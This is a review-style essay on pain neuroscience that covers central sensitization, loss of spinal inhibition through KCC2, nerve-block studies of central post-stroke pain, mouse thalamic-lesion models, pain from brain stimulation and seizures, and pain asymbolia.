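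The experiment measured a reflex, not pain. The rats were decerebrate, meaning that the upper parts of the brain were disconnected from the spinal cord (Wall and Woolf, 1984). IASP's current definition, as given in *Central Sensitization and Pain*, also describes how neurons respond to their input. It does not require a lesion or that the person be in pain.

### What changes in the dorsal horn

A neuron that responds only to pinching can start responding to touch because it already has connections from touch fibres. Latremoliere and Woolf explain that most of the synapses on a dorsal horn neuron are too weak to make it fire. A neuron that fires when something pinches the thumb may also receive faint signals from touch fibres in the thumb and from nociceptors in the wrist. Sensitization and a loss of inhibition both make these faint signals strong enough to make the neuron fire. When researchers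 block inhibitory transmitters in an animal's spinal cord, moving a few hairs can make the animal behave as if it were in pain.

Central sensitization usually begins with prolonged firing in C fibres. A single pinch is not enough, because many fibres have to fire for tens of seconds. Repeated heating above 49 °C produces this firing, as do 10 to 20 seconds of electrical pulses at one per second. The stimulus need not damage tissue, but one that does almost always causes some sensitization.

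C fibres release glutamate, which acts on two main types of receptor on the dorsal horn neuron. AMPA receptors respond immediately and excite the neuron briefly. NMDA receptors do little at first, because a magnesium ion sits in each receptor's pore, held there by the negative voltage inside the neuron. C fibres also release two small proteins, substance P and CGRP, and substance P excites the neuron for seconds at a time. If the C fibres keep firing, these slow excitations add up. The voltage becomes less negative, the magnesium ions leave the pores, and glutamate can open the NMDA receptors and let calcium into the neuron.

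Calcium activates several kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate to other proteins. The added phosphate makes the glutamate receptors pass more current, and the neuron moves extra AMPA receptors from its internal stores to the synapse. The kinases also reduce the potassium currents that restrain the neuron and weaken the inhibition it receives. The same amount of glutamate now has a larger effect. Synapses that the C fibres did not activate also become stronger, including those of touch fibres, so a brush on the skin can make the neuron fire. The brain then receives a signal through a pathway that normally responds to pinches and burns.

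Experiments with drugs that block NMDA receptors support this account. In animals, these drugs prevent the increase in excitability and can reverse it once it has begun. *Central sensitization* (Woolf, 2010) reports that in people, the NMDA blocker ketamine reduces secondary hyperalgesia after an experimental burn, but not the ordinary pain that Aδ fibres carry. Latremoliere and Woolf list several other transmitters and enzymes that can also produce central sensitization, and conclude that no single molecular mechanism defines it.

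The changes normally reverse within tens of minutes to several hours, as other enzymes remove the phosphate and the neuron takes the extra receptors back inside. Longer-lasting sensitization requires the neuron to switch on genes and make new proteins, which generally happens after inflammation or nerve injury but not after C-fibre activity alone. Latremoliere and Woolf consider the short form useful because an animal with a tender leg will rest it until it heals. They regard sensitization as a disease process if the inflammation never ends, as in rheumatoid arthritis, or if the sensitivity continues when nothing is wrong with the tissue.

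### Wind-up, potentiation and the spread to other synapses

Researchers sometimes use "wind-up" and "central sensitization" interchangeably. *The Path to Discovery of Windup and Central Sensitization* (Mendell, 2022) describes how Mendell and Wall discovered wind-up in 1965. They stimulated a nerve in a cat's leg every 1.3 seconds and recorded the response in the spinal cord. The response to A fibres stayed the same, while the response to C fibres lasted longer with each pulse. The effect of each C-fibre signal lasted about three seconds, so the next signal arrived before that effect had faded.

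Wind-up is a response that grows during a series of identical stimuli and disappears within tens of seconds of the last one. Central sensitization is the change that remains afterwards. Repeated C-fibre pulses can cause both, but central sensitization can also develop without wind-up.

Long-term potentiation is a lasting increase in the strength of a synapse, caused by activity at that synapse. Neuroscientists discovered it in 1973 in the hippocampus, where they associate it with memory. Something similar occurs in the dorsal horn. Early experiments produced it there with 100 pulses per second, much faster than C fibres normally fire, but two pulses per second later proved enough for some neurons that project to the periaqueductal grey.

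Latremoliere and Woolf prefer not to use the term "long-term potentiation" for the spinal cord, because the effect there lasts hours and leaves nothing equivalent to a long-term memory. Strengthening only the active C-fibre synapses also can't explain why touching undamaged skin hurts. A 2026 review, *Chronic Pain*, still compares the changes in the dorsal horn to long-term potentiation, and suggests that they let pain pathways "memorize" harmful stimuli. The comparison fits the chemistry well, since both depend on NMDA receptors and calcium, but it can make the spinal change sound more permanent than it usually is.

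Pain from touching undamaged skin depends on heterosynaptic facilitation, in which activity at one group of synapses strengthens inactive ones. For example, C fibres from a burnt thumb can strengthen the connections of touch fibres from the wrist. The signal that spreads within the neuron from active to inactive synapses may be calcium from its internal stores or nitric oxide, a gas that diffuses quickly through tissue.

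### Experiments on volunteers

Unlike Woolf's rats, people can say whether a touch hurts. Many of the human experiments use capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot. It activates nociceptors without injuring the skin.

In an early study described in Woolf's 2010 review, Robert LaMotte and colleagues injected capsaicin into volunteers' skin. The injection caused intense pain for a few minutes, then left three overlapping zones of sensitivity. Heat hurt more than usual close to the injection for one to two hours. Stroking hurt over a larger area for several hours. Pinpricks hurt more than usual over the largest area, for up to 24 hours. Numbing the skin before the injection prevented the wider sensitivity to touch and pinpricks. A tight band that stopped circulation in the skin did not prevent the sensitivity from spreading, so the spread was probably not just due to capsaicin seeping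 into the surrounding area.

In 1992 LaMotte, Erik Torebjörk and their colleagues adapted Woolf's electrical check for people. They stimulated single touch fibres through a fine electrode inside a nerve, which caused a painless feeling of touch. They then injected capsaicin so that the skin served by the fibre fell within the tender zone. The same stimulation now hurt, even after they numbed that patch of skin. The electrode had bypassed the skin's receptors, so the change must have been in how the spinal cord or brain processed the signal. This is the best evidence that central sensitization can turn touch into pain in humans. The tenderness to touch lasted about two hours.

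Electrical stimulation can cause sensitization too. In two studies, researchers gave volunteers high-frequency pulses of the kind that cause long-term potentiation. The stimulated skin became more sensitive, and in the skin next to it, light touch hurt and pinpricks hurt more than before. In another experiment, repeated capsaicin injections hurt less each time, while the surrounding skin kept getting more tender. The degree of sensitization therefore doesn't depend only on how much the original stimulus hurts.

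The effects can also spread far from the original stimulus. Capsaicin on one side of the body made the other side tender in most volunteers, though later and less strongly. Acid in the lower oesophagus made the upper oesophagus and the chest wall more sensitive.

Whether sensitization outlasts its cause seems to depend on the cause. When Koltzenburg and Torebjörk used mustard oil instead of capsaicin, touch hurt only while C fibres kept sending low-level signals. Woolf notes that all these experiments had to avoid real injury. The experiments show that central sensitization can increase pain for hours in healthy people, but not that it can do so for years.

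### How GABA can lose its effect

Nerve injury can cause longer-lasting sensitization by interfering with inhibition. GABA and glycine, the main inhibitory transmitters in the spinal cord, open channels that let chloride through the neuron's membrane. Normally, a protein called KCC2 pumps chloride out of the neuron, so chloride flows in when the channels open. Because chloride ions are negative, the inflow makes the inside of the neuron more negative, and the neuron becomes less likely to fire.

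Coull, Boudreau and colleagues (2003), in *Trans-synaptic shift in anion gradient in spinal lamina I neurons*, found that pain-signalling neurons in rats' spinal cords had less of the chloride pump KCC2 after a nerve injury outside the cord. Chloride therefore accumulated inside the neurons, so GABA could excite them. Blocking or reducing KCC2 was enough to make even uninjured rats more sensitive.

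*Ionic Plasticity* describes their later work on the cause of this loss. Microglia released a protein called BDNF, which led neurons to lose KCC2. Injecting activated microglia into the rats made GABA excitatory.

The Nernst equation shows how much chloride this takes. It gives the reversal potential, the voltage at which chloride has no overall tendency to flow in or out. At body temperature it is approximately:

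reversal potential = −61.5 millivolts × log₁₀(chloride outside ÷ chloride inside)

If the chloride concentration is 120 millimoles per litre outside the neuron and 6 inside, the ratio is 20, its logarithm is 1.30, and the reversal potential is about −80 millivolts. If the inside concentration rises to 20 millimoles per litre, the ratio falls to 6, its logarithm falls to 0.78, and the reversal potential becomes about −48 millivolts.

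When GABA opens the chloride channels, the neuron's voltage moves towards the chloride reversal potential. If the neuron rests at −65 millivolts, a reversal potential of −80 moves it further from firing, while one of −48 moves it closer. The reversal potential reaches −65 when the chloride concentration inside the neuron is about 10.5 millimolar, so a rise from 6 to 10.5 is enough to stop GABA from making this neuron more negative.

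GABA could still inhibit the neuron through shunting, in which open channels make the membrane leaky and let some of the excitatory current escape. Prescott, Sejnowski and De Koninck (2006), in *Reduction of anion reversal potential subverts the inhibitory control of firing rate*, tested whether shunting would be enough. They simulated a lamina I neuron with excitatory and inhibitory synapses on a computer and measured how often it fired at different reversal potentials. The first column of the following table gives the corresponding chloride concentrations inside the neuron, calculated using the Nernst equation with 120 millimoles per litre outside. These figures are approximate, partly because GABA channels also let some bicarbonate through.

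| Chloride inside (millimoles per litre) | Reversal potential (millivolts) | Effect of inhibitory input on the simulated neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 8.7 | −70 | Normal inhibition |
| 10.5 to 12.7 | −65 to −60 | Weaker inhibition |
| 15.3 | −55 | Almost no inhibition |
| 18.5 to 22.3 | −50 to −45 | Excitation |

Shunting reduced the excitation in the model but did little to reduce firing. A leaky membrane also changes voltage more quickly, which lets the neuron recharge sooner after each spike. When the input was strong enough to keep the average voltage above the firing threshold, the faster recharging outweighed the reduction in excitation. The pattern in the table was similar across types of simulated neuron, although a type that fires only once in response to a steady current did not lose its inhibition until about −50 millivolts.

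Recordings from living rats are consistent with the simulation. Keller, Beggs and colleagues (2007), in *Transformation of the output of spinal lamina I neurons after nerve injury*, studied neurons that carry pain signals from the spinal cord to the brainstem. In uninjured rats, 8 of 38 neurons (21 per cent) responded to a brush or touch. Two to three weeks after a nerve injury, 7 of 12 did (58 per cent). The average response to a pinch rose from 10 to 22 spikes per second. Neurons in injured rats also kept firing much longer after the pinch ended, and many fired in spontaneous bursts, which Keller and colleagues never saw in uninjured rats.

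They then produced similar changes in uninjured rats. They put activated microglia on the spinal cord and tested four neurons that had responded only to painful stimuli. Within two to three hours, all four began to respond to touch. A drug that blocks chloride transport had the same effect on two such neurons within an hour. Few neurons were tested, but the treatments acted directly on the cord, so sensitive skin can't explain the results. The three changes also resemble three symptoms that patients report: allodynia, hyperalgesia and spontaneous pain. However, the rats were under anaesthetic, so the recordings show that the signal to the brain changed but can't show whether the rats' feelings did.

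Recent reviews describe this mechanism as important but incomplete. *Calpains at the Crossroads of Spinal Cord Physiology, Plasticity, and Pathology* (2025) reports that KCC2 also falls in the dorsal horn below a spinal cord injury, and that researchers have linked lower KCC2 in the human dorsal horn to chronic pain. *Neuroimmune regulation of visceral pain* (2026) notes that most of the evidence still comes from animals. BDNF's role may also depend on sex, since *Neuropathic pain; what we know and what we should do about it* reports that BDNF reduces KCC2 in male rats but not in females.

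Inhibition can also fail in other ways. *Afferent Fiber Activity-Induced Cytoplasmic Calcium Signaling in Parvalbumin-Positive Inhibitory Interneurons* (Hagenston, Ben Ayed and Bading, 2019) describes a group of inhibitory neurons that normally keep touch signals out of the pain circuits. After a nerve injury, these neurons form fewer synapses, and touch signals get through. Some researchers have also found that inhibitory neurons die after nerve injury, but one laboratory found no significant loss.

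### A threshold model

A simple formula shows why different faults can produce the same symptoms:

output = max(0, (excitation − inhibition) × input − threshold)

The output is the signal that a dorsal horn neuron sends towards the brain, and "max" means that the output can't fall below zero. The values in this table are invented. Touch has a strength of 1 and a pinch 4.

| Change | Excitation | Inhibition | Threshold | Output for touch | Output for pinch |
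|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Weaker inhibition | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Stronger excitatory synapses | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| More excitable neuron | 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.75 |

In the first row, excitation and inhibition nearly cancel, so touch gives (2 − 1.5) × 1 − 1 = −0.5, and the output is zero. Reducing inhibition to 0.5 gives (2 − 0.5) × 1 − 1 = 0.5. The neuron now responds to touch, the equivalent of allodynia, and responds five times as strongly to a pinch, the equivalent of hyperalgesia. This single change also lowers the weakest stimulus that produces a response from 2 to about 0.67. That minimum is the threshold divided by the difference between excitation and inhibition.

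The second and third rows have the same outputs although the faults are different, so a doctor who tested only responses to touch and pinching could not tell whether the patient had lost inhibition or gained excitation.

In every row, the output is zero when the input is zero, so this model, like Craig's model of lost cooling signals, explains pain in response to a stimulus but not continuous burning. To produce spontaneous pain, the neuron would need background input or would have to fire on its own, as neurons seem to do in the bursts that Keller and colleagues recorded.

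Few published models go much further towards explaining chronic pain. *Mathematical models for pain* (Lang, Lundh and Ortiz-Catalan, 2020) searched 560 articles and found only 13 that modelled how pain arises, 10 for nociceptive pain and 3 for neuropathic pain. Most of the other relevant articles used algorithms to classify whether people were in pain. A 1981 model of the pathway from skin to cortex distinguished fast stinging pain from slow burning pain, but needed more than 70 parameters. A 1989 model reduced the dorsal horn to three equations and reproduced the main features of acute pain, but its parameters were not based on measurements.

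In the most relevant model that Lang and colleagues describe, Rho and Prescott (2012) found that several small changes in a neuron's parameters could together make it fire repeatedly or in bursts. A circuit could therefore become too responsive without a large fault in any one component. An emulation would need values for many of the same parameters.

### How the term has stretched

Doctors have to infer central sensitization from symptoms, which can be misleading. If pressing on a knee hurts more than it should, either the nociceptors in the knee or the neurons in the spinal cord could be too sensitive. Woolf accepts that tenderness alone can't prove central sensitization. It is more likely if healthy tissue far from the injury is tender, if pain outlasts the stimulus, or if pain builds up quickly when the stimulus is repeated.

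Some patients have several of these signs. One study compared 48 people who had painful knee osteoarthritis with 24 healthy people. Light pressure hurt the patients more, both at the knee and elsewhere, and their pain built up more when the pressure was repeated. More sensitive patients tended to have more pain, but their sensitivity did not correlate with the damage on their scans. This is reasonable evidence that something beyond the joint affects the pain, although it does not show that the change is in the dorsal horn.

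Many studies use a questionnaire instead. The Central Sensitization Inventory has 25 questions, each scored from 0 to 4, for a maximum of 100. A 2025 trial protocol, *Patient-Centered Chronic Spinal Pain Management Using Exercise and Neuromodulation*, treats a score of 40 or more as clinically relevant central sensitization, so a person can reach the threshold by answering "always" to 10 questions. Several questions cover poor concentration, forgetfulness, sadness, anxiety and childhood trauma rather than pain, as Lefaucheur (2026) notes in *The intrinsic reason why the term “central sensitization” should be refined*.

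A person could score highly on the inventory because they are depressed and sleeping badly. *Risk factors of nociplastic pain in patients with autoimmune arthritis* (2025) warns that depression, or low mood while answering, may significantly bias the result. A 2026 letter, *Meditations on Methodological Issues in Clinical Investigations of “Central Sensitization” (Jonah XII)*, calls it circular to use the inventory to investigate central sensitization, because such a study assumes that the questions measure it. These critics are right, because the inventory measures neither the input to a person's pain neurons nor the output, though it may help to identify people who are struggling with many symptoms. *Limited content overlap between commonly used self-report instruments for central (pain) sensitization* explains that researchers keep using questionnaires largely because the alternatives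 are slow or expensive.

The term has also broadened in other ways. *Is the Central Sensitization in Chronic Nonspecific Low Back Pain Structural Phenomenon* (2025) describes people with central sensitization as also sensitive to bright light, loud sounds and pesticides. Stronger touch synapses in the dorsal horn would not explain why a bright lamp is unpleasant, though perhaps one underlying change makes several senses more sensitive in some people.

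Lefaucheur thinks "central sensitization" has become too vague to be informative, and proposes replacing it with three terms. "Spinal sensitization" would cover changes in the dorsal horn, "pain-related brain network sensitization" changes in the brain, and "psychosocial-related sensitization" the effects of stress and personal history. Separating the spinal cord from the brain would help, since most of the detailed evidence concerns the cord. The third term could prolong the confusion, because Lefaucheur himself says the networks involved have no specific role in producing pain signals.

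*Beyond Synovitis*, a 2026 review on arthritis, agrees with Cohen that "central sensitization" and "nociplastic pain" are not interchangeable, since the first is a process in neurons and the second is a clinical description. Someone with a fresh burn can have central sensitization without nociplastic pain, because the burn explains the pain. A patient with fibromyalgia has nociplastic pain by definition, and central sensitization is one possible explanation for it.

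The sensitivity also often fades when signals from the body stop, which critics can cite as evidence against a central change. Woolf reports that injecting local anaesthetic into the muscles of people with fibromyalgia suggested that signals from the muscles help to maintain their sensitization. He argues that such relief doesn't rule out a central change, because the signals may be sustaining it. This is true, but it makes the idea hard to test in an individual patient, because central sensitization is suggested if the pain continues after an injection and still possible if it stops.

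### Whether sensitization can run away

Some of the chemistry of central sensitization could support a runaway loop, in which pain signals make the circuit more responsive and the circuit then produces more pain signals. Calcium activates enzymes called calpains, which cut up KCC2. The loss of KCC2 weakens inhibition, which makes it easier for NMDA receptors to let in more calcium.

A loop like this can amplify a signal by a limited amount. If each increase in the signal causes a further increase that is a fraction *f* of its size, and *f* is less than 1, the total increase is the first increase divided by (1 − *f*). The loop doubles the original effect if *f* is 0.5 and multiplies it by 10 if *f* is 0.9. If *f* reaches 1, the signal keeps growing until something else limits it, such as the neuron's maximum firing rate.

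In healthy people, the loop appears to stay well below that point. If it didn't, one injection of capsaicin could cause permanent pain, but the sensitivity it causes disappears within about a day. *Substance P and pain chronicity* cites recent results suggesting that even the chloride disturbance after nerve injury may be temporary. The neurons that Keller and colleagues recorded from after nerve injury responded about twice as strongly to a pinch, a large but limited increase.

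The simulation by Prescott and colleagues shows how the word "runaway" could sometimes be accurate. Extra GABA compensated for a small loss of the chloride gradient, but not for a loss beyond a critical point. The more the neuron depended on this compensation, the more suddenly its inhibition could fail. If GABA then became excitatory, a circuit through which the neuron normally inhibited itself would excite it instead. Nobody has shown that this happens in people with chronic pain.

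Sensitization can also last a long time without such a collapse. Latremoliere and Woolf report that once sensitization has begun, C-fibre activity too weak to have started it can maintain it for days. A small source of signals that a doctor might overlook, such as a slightly inflamed joint or a damaged nerve, could therefore sustain a much larger pain.

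## Whether central pain needs signals from the body

When a stroke leaves a patient with burning pain in one hand, the hand itself is usually unharmed, but it still sends signals about warmth, pressure and the position of the fingers. The damaged brain may produce the pain without these signals, or it may respond to them as if they indicated injury. The pain may also need signals from the hand to start but not to continue.

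Numbing the hand can help decide between these explanations. If the brain is misreading signals from the hand, the pain should stop when the signals do. If the brain produces the pain without those signals, or if the pain now sustains itself, the pain should continue while the hand is numb.

### Numbing the painful limb

Haroutounian, Ford and colleagues (2018), in *How central is central poststroke pain?*, carried out this test on eight patients who definitely had central post-stroke pain in an arm or leg. Guided by ultrasound, they injected the local anaesthetic lidocaine around the nerves that serve the painful limb. Lidocaine blocks the sodium channels that nerve fibres need to carry signals. Thirty minutes later, seven patients had no pain at all, and the eighth had more than 50 per cent relief. The median score for spontaneous pain fell from 6.5 out of 10 to 0. The American Pain Society's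 *PAIN Summary* adds that even the eighth patient was free of pain at some point during the half hour. (A later review, *Development of repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation for central poststroke pain*, wrongly reports that only half of the patients had relief.)

The block also abolished all the patients' oversensitivity to touch and temperature, but that would happen whatever caused the pain, because signals from a brush or a cold roller could no longer reach the brain. The loss of spontaneous pain is the surprising result. Haroutounian and colleagues concluded that the brain is unlikely to generate this pain on its own, and that oversensitive neurons probably turn ordinary signals from the limb into pain.

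Chance is a poor explanation for the result. If each patient's pain had been equally likely to rise or fall, the probability of all eight changing in the same direction would be 2 in 256, or 0.008, which is also the P value that Haroutounian and colleagues report. But eight patients are too few to show how common complete relief is. Seven of the eight had it, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47 to almost 100 per cent.

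The more serious weakness is that nobody received a dummy injection. trials.co's *Peripheral Sensory Input in Central Post Stroke Pain (CPSP)* lists the study as single-group and unblinded. Patients who feel a limb go numb have good reason to expect relief, and expectation can reduce pain. Expectation alone would still rarely eliminate pain in seven of eight people, especially as most drug trials in central post-stroke pain have not shown large effects.

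The researchers also accepted only patients whose entire painful area a nerve block could cover. Many people have central pain in the face, or down one whole side of the body, and their pain might not depend on signals from the body in the same way.

Even if the block worked by stopping signals from the limb, those signals may have been abnormal. The American Pain Society mentions evidence from animals that damage to the brain or spinal cord can make sensory neurons outside them overexcitable. If this happened in the patient, the nerves might have been sending too many signals, and a nerve block would relieve the pain whether or not the brain was processing those signals incorrectly. Recording from single fibres in patients' nerves could help to show whether they are overactive.

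### Lidocaine in the blood

Some of the lidocaine from a nerve block enters the blood and reaches the brain, where it could suppress overactive neurons directly. If so, pain relief after the block would not show whether the pain depends on signals from the limb.

This is a realistic possibility, because lidocaine infused into a vein can reduce central pain. In *Intravenous lidocaine relieves spinal cord injury pain* (2005), 24 people with neuropathic pain at or below a spinal cord injury received lidocaine and a placebo on separate occasions, without knowing which was which. Lidocaine, given at 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight over 30 minutes, relieved pain better than the placebo. However, SCIRE Project's *PN Table 26 Anaesthetic Medications for Post SCI Pain* (2023) also includes a trial in which lidocaine did no better than a placebo. That trial had only 10 patients and used half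 the dose, so it could have missed a real effect.

The two studies may have used similar amounts of lidocaine. A person who weighs 70 kilograms would receive 350 milligrams in the 2005 trial. Haroutounian and colleagues used a 2 per cent solution, which contains 20 milligrams per millilitre, so 17.5 millilitres would hold the same dose. That is close to the volume an anaesthetist might use to numb a whole limb. But lidocaine injected around a nerve enters the blood slowly, so its peak concentration in the blood should be lower than after an infusion of the same amount.

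In one experiment on rats with nerve injuries, lidocaine infused into a vein suppressed oversensitivity to touch, and some of the effect remained three weeks later. Lidocaine injected around the nerves or the spinal cord temporarily blocked them but had no such effect. This shows that lidocaine in the blood can act on neuropathic pain in a way that numbing a nerve does not.

Haroutounian and colleagues measured the lidocaine in their patients' blood, but did not compare them with patients who had the same concentration and no nerve block. A fairer test would be to inject the same dose into a muscle elsewhere in the body. If the pain continued, the original relief must have come mainly from blocking the nerves. Complete relief in seven patients would be a very large effect for lidocaine in the blood, so the nerve block is the more likely explanation.

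### A placebo-controlled trial

Inserm, France's national medical research institute, has organised a larger trial, *The Role of Peripheral Afferents in Modulating Post-stroke Central Pain*. According to the trial directory DecenTrialz, it will randomly assign 36 patients at two hospitals near Paris to nerve blocks with lidocaine, a longer-acting anaesthetic called levobupivacaine, or salt water. Each patient will have two blocks, 14 days apart. Patients must have had central pain for at least six months and have a pain score of at least 4 out of 10 before each block. MedPath lists the main measure as the change in pain 45 minutes after each injection.

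The trial began on 9 February 2024. According to its registry entry of 22 April 2026, it was still recruiting and was expected to finish on 8 September 2026. The entry listed no results.

If salt water relieves the pain as well as the anaesthetics do, the 2018 result will look like a placebo effect. If the anaesthetics work much better, that explanation will be unlikely. But both anaesthetics also enter the blood, so the trial can't fully separate their effect on the nerves from their effect on the brain. It may also be hard to keep patients from guessing their treatment, because only the anaesthetics numb the limb. Asking patients which treatment they think they received would show how serious this problem was.

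### Mice with damage to the thalamus

In *The role of spinal neurons targeted by corticospinal neurons*, researchers destroyed the main sensory relay in the thalamus of mice. The mice became oversensitive to touch, but only if the spinal neurons that receive signals from the cortex were working. From the third day after the damage, and for at least three weeks, the oversensitive mice pulled a hind paw away from a fine filament pressing with only 0.16 grams of force.

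The researchers tracked activity using Fos, a protein that many neurons make after a burst of firing. Damage to the thalamus caused little Fos to appear in the cortex or spinal cord until the researchers touched the paw. The same touch had a much smaller effect in mice without the damage. The damaged system was therefore over-responding to a harmless signal, as the misreading explanation predicts. However, Fos can miss weak, steady firing, so the result doesn't rule out some spontaneous activity.

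To test the role of the spinal neurons, the researchers either used tetanus toxin to block the neurons' transmitter release before the damage to the thalamus, or silenced them temporarily afterwards.

A mouse can withdraw its paw by reflex, so the researchers also tested whether the mice disliked the touch. Mice usually prefer a dark chamber to a white one. After four days of having a paw touched repeatedly in the dark chamber, mice with thalamic damage avoided that chamber. Silencing the spinal neurons made them avoid it less. Avoidance is better evidence than a reflex that the touch was unpleasant, but it concerns pain from touch, not continuous burning pain.

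Activating the spinal neurons in undamaged mice reproduced only part of the condition. The mice withdrew more often from light filaments, but they did not lick or guard the paw, or avoid the chamber where researchers touched the paw. The spinal neurons were necessary for the oversensitivity but not sufficient, so the damaged brain must have contributed something else.

Gritsch, Bali and colleagues (2016), in *Functional characterization of a mouse model for central post-stroke pain*, seem at first to have found the opposite. They caused bleeding in the same part of the thalamus, then blocked a large group of pain fibres in the paw. The block did not make the mice less sensitive to touch. Destroying a group of pain-signalling neurons near the surface of the dorsal horn also made no difference, either 28 days before the bleeding or 14 days after it. But injecting lidocaine into the damaged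 thalamus returned responses to touch and cold to normal.

These findings are compatible with the other mouse study, because neither treatment blocked all the signals from the paw. Touch signals travel mainly in thicker fibres that end in the deep dorsal horn, which contains the neurons silenced in the later study. Signals from a harmless touch could reach the brain by this route, and the overexcitable thalamus could then help turn them into pain. If so, blocking either the signals or the thalamus would stop the response.

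The evidence from the thalamic injection is limited. Only four mice received each treatment, and the volume of lidocaine was about 17 times that of the enzyme used to cause the bleeding, so the drug could have spread to neighbouring regions. Gritsch and colleagues also note that they did not test spontaneous pain, which may have a different cause.

### Pain from activity in the brain

Abnormal activity in the brain can cause pain without a signal of harm from the body. In 2012, the neurologist Laure Mazzola and her colleagues reported on 4,160 electrical stimulations delivered through electrodes deep in the brains of 164 people with epilepsy. Only 1.4 per cent of the stimulations, just under 60, caused pain, and these were concentrated in the posterior insula and the neighbouring inner part of the parietal operculum.

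The percentage is low partly because the electrodes were spread across all the lobes of the brain. The low percentage also shows that exciting the cortex does not usually hurt. The activity has to occur in certain places, and even there it does not always cause pain.

Stimulating the thalamus can also cause pain, including in people who have lost feeling in the corresponding part of the body. Chien and colleagues report that neurons responding to painful, hot or cold stimuli are densest around the lower rear border of the thalamus's main sensory relay, close to the area where strokes most often cause pain. The 2024 mouse study cites findings that stimulating this relay causes a burning sensation more readily in patients with central pain than in people with other chronic pain. This suggests the damaged system responds differently to the same current.

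An electrode excites more than the neurons beside it. Chien and colleagues compared the part of the body where patients felt a stimulation with the part that nearby neurons responded to. At 122 sites where the current caused sensations such as pressure or vibration, the two overlapped only 54 per cent of the time. One likely reason is that the current also activated fibres passing through to other areas. So although thalamic stimulation can show that a pattern of activity is enough to cause pain, it can't always identify the cells responsible.

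Electrical stimulation also supplies an artificial input, so it can't show that the brain would produce the same activity unaided, but epileptic seizures can. In 1983 the neurologists Bryan Young and Warren Blume reported that 24 of 858 patients with epilepsy (2.8 per cent) had painful seizures. In 2011 Jean Isnard and his colleagues described a patient whose painful seizures began in the posterior insula. Stimulating the area also caused pain, and destroying a small part of it with heat stopped the seizures.

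Painful seizures show that the brain can produce pain without a signal of harm from the body, and they are the best evidence that it can generate pain by itself. But the patients' bodies kept sending normal signals during the seizures, so the seizures do not show that the brain could produce pain if it received no signals at all. Seizures also differ from central pain, which can continue for years. In a seizure, large groups of neurons fire together, usually for seconds or minutes.

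Some people who have had a segment of spinal cord removed feel burning pain in their legs. Their pain is closer to a test of whether the brain can produce pain without incoming signals, although overactive cells above the gap may still be sending signals to the brain.

### What the explanations predict without a body

A model of the brain's pain regions might have no body attached. Its designers could give it no sensory input, random input, or input that resembles the signals from a real body. A simple equation shows why the choice could matter:

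next activity = own firing + (gain × input) + (feedback × current activity) − threshold

In this example, which uses invented numbers, "activity" is the output of a pain circuit and ranges from 0 to 10. A healthy circuit has no firing of its own, a gain of 1, no feedback and a threshold of 2. A resting body sends it a steady input of 1. The random input is 4 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so it also averages 1.

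| Circuit | No input | Steady input from a resting body | Random input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 0 | Brief rises to 2 |
| Fires on its own (own firing 5) | 3 | 4 | 3, with rises to 7 |
| Misreads input (gain 5) | 0 | 3 | 0, with jumps to 10 |
| Sustains itself (feedback 1.5), starting at 0 | 0 | 0 | Brief rises, until strong inputs close together push it to 10, where it stays |
| Sustains itself (feedback 1.5), starting at 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

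If the fault lies in how the circuit processes its input, the circuit goes silent when that input is cut off. The nerve-block study supports this explanation for at least some patients with central post-stroke pain, and the mouse studies support it for oversensitivity to touch. A model with this fault could be quiet when its designers tested it without input, then become highly active when they connected it to a realistic virtual body. Random input would not be a safe substitute for the body's signals, because the circuit would amplify it too.

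If the circuit fires on its own, changing its input can't prevent the activity. Painful seizures show that this can happen in people, and neurons that burst spontaneously after losing their input might do something similar in central pain. The nerve blocks are evidence against this being the usual cause of pain in a limb after a stroke. But the block in Haroutounian and colleagues' study could have lowered activity just below the level that causes pain. For example, if the circuit's own firing were 1.5 and its gain were 2, a steady input of 1 would produce an activity of 1.5, and no input would produce 0. The circuit's own firing would then contribute to the pain but not be enough to cause it alone.

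The evidence for self-sustaining pain is weaker. The closest example is the abnormal firing that continued in the thalamus of injured rats after researchers cut the spinal cord, but nobody knows whether the rats felt pain from it. In the stroke patients, fully self-sustaining pain should have continued after the nerve block, but a loop of neural activity that fades within half an hour of losing its input would fit the results.

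The last two rows of the table describe the same circuit with different starting activity. A model that copied only the connections might therefore start quiet, while one that also copied the activity at the moment of recording might start in the high state and stay there. Restoring normal input would not lower the activity, because in this example the feedback is strong enough to keep it at its maximum.

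Giving a brain model no input could also create a new fault. The equation keeps its values fixed, but real neurons change when they lose their usual signals, and some thalamic neurons start to fire in bursts. The nerve blocks can't show whether a long period without input would be safe, because they stopped signals from only one limb, the researchers measured the main result after 30 minutes, and the patients' brains still received signals from the rest of the body.

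## Damage and treatments that reduce pain

Most people with damage to the brain's pain circuits never develop central pain. Some lesions make a pinch hurt less, and others leave people able to recognise pain but indifferent to it. In at least one patient, a second lesion ended the central pain that an earlier one had caused.

### Feeling pain without minding it

In 1928 Paul Schilder and his colleague Stengel described a woman who hardly reacted when they pricked, pinched or struck her. She never pulled her arm back with any force or tried to avoid the examiner, according to their account, quoted in *Pain suffering and the self*. She could still tell sharp from dull all over her body. This condition, called pain asymbolia, is rare. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts about 30 published cases, although *Pain asymbolia*, a German review, suggests doctors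 may be missing others.

*Asymbolia for pain* (Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda, 1988) is the best-known case series. It describes six patients, five of whom had had a stroke and one of whom had bleeding from a head injury. All could recognise a painful stimulus, but they did not pull away from it, wherever on the body doctors applied it, and they showed little or no appropriate emotion. They seemed unable to learn to protect themselves, and this did not worry them. The lesions were on the left in four patients and on the right in two. They varied in size, but all included the insula.

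Berthier and colleagues concluded that the lesions had disconnected the sensory cortex from the limbic system, a group of regions involved in emotion. The neurologist Norman Geschwind had proposed this earlier. On this account, the signal still reaches the areas that identify a pinprick but no longer reaches those that make it unpleasant.

Two of the findings don't fit this explanation well. The patients also failed to react to threatening gestures, and five of them ignored spoken threats, though neither kind of threat involves a pain signal. And a lesion on one side of the brain had made them indifferent to pain on both sides of the body. *Pain Asymbolia as Depersonalization for Pain Experience* proposes instead that the patients feel detached from their own experience, so harm to the body no longer seems to concern them. This would more easily explain why they ignored threats.

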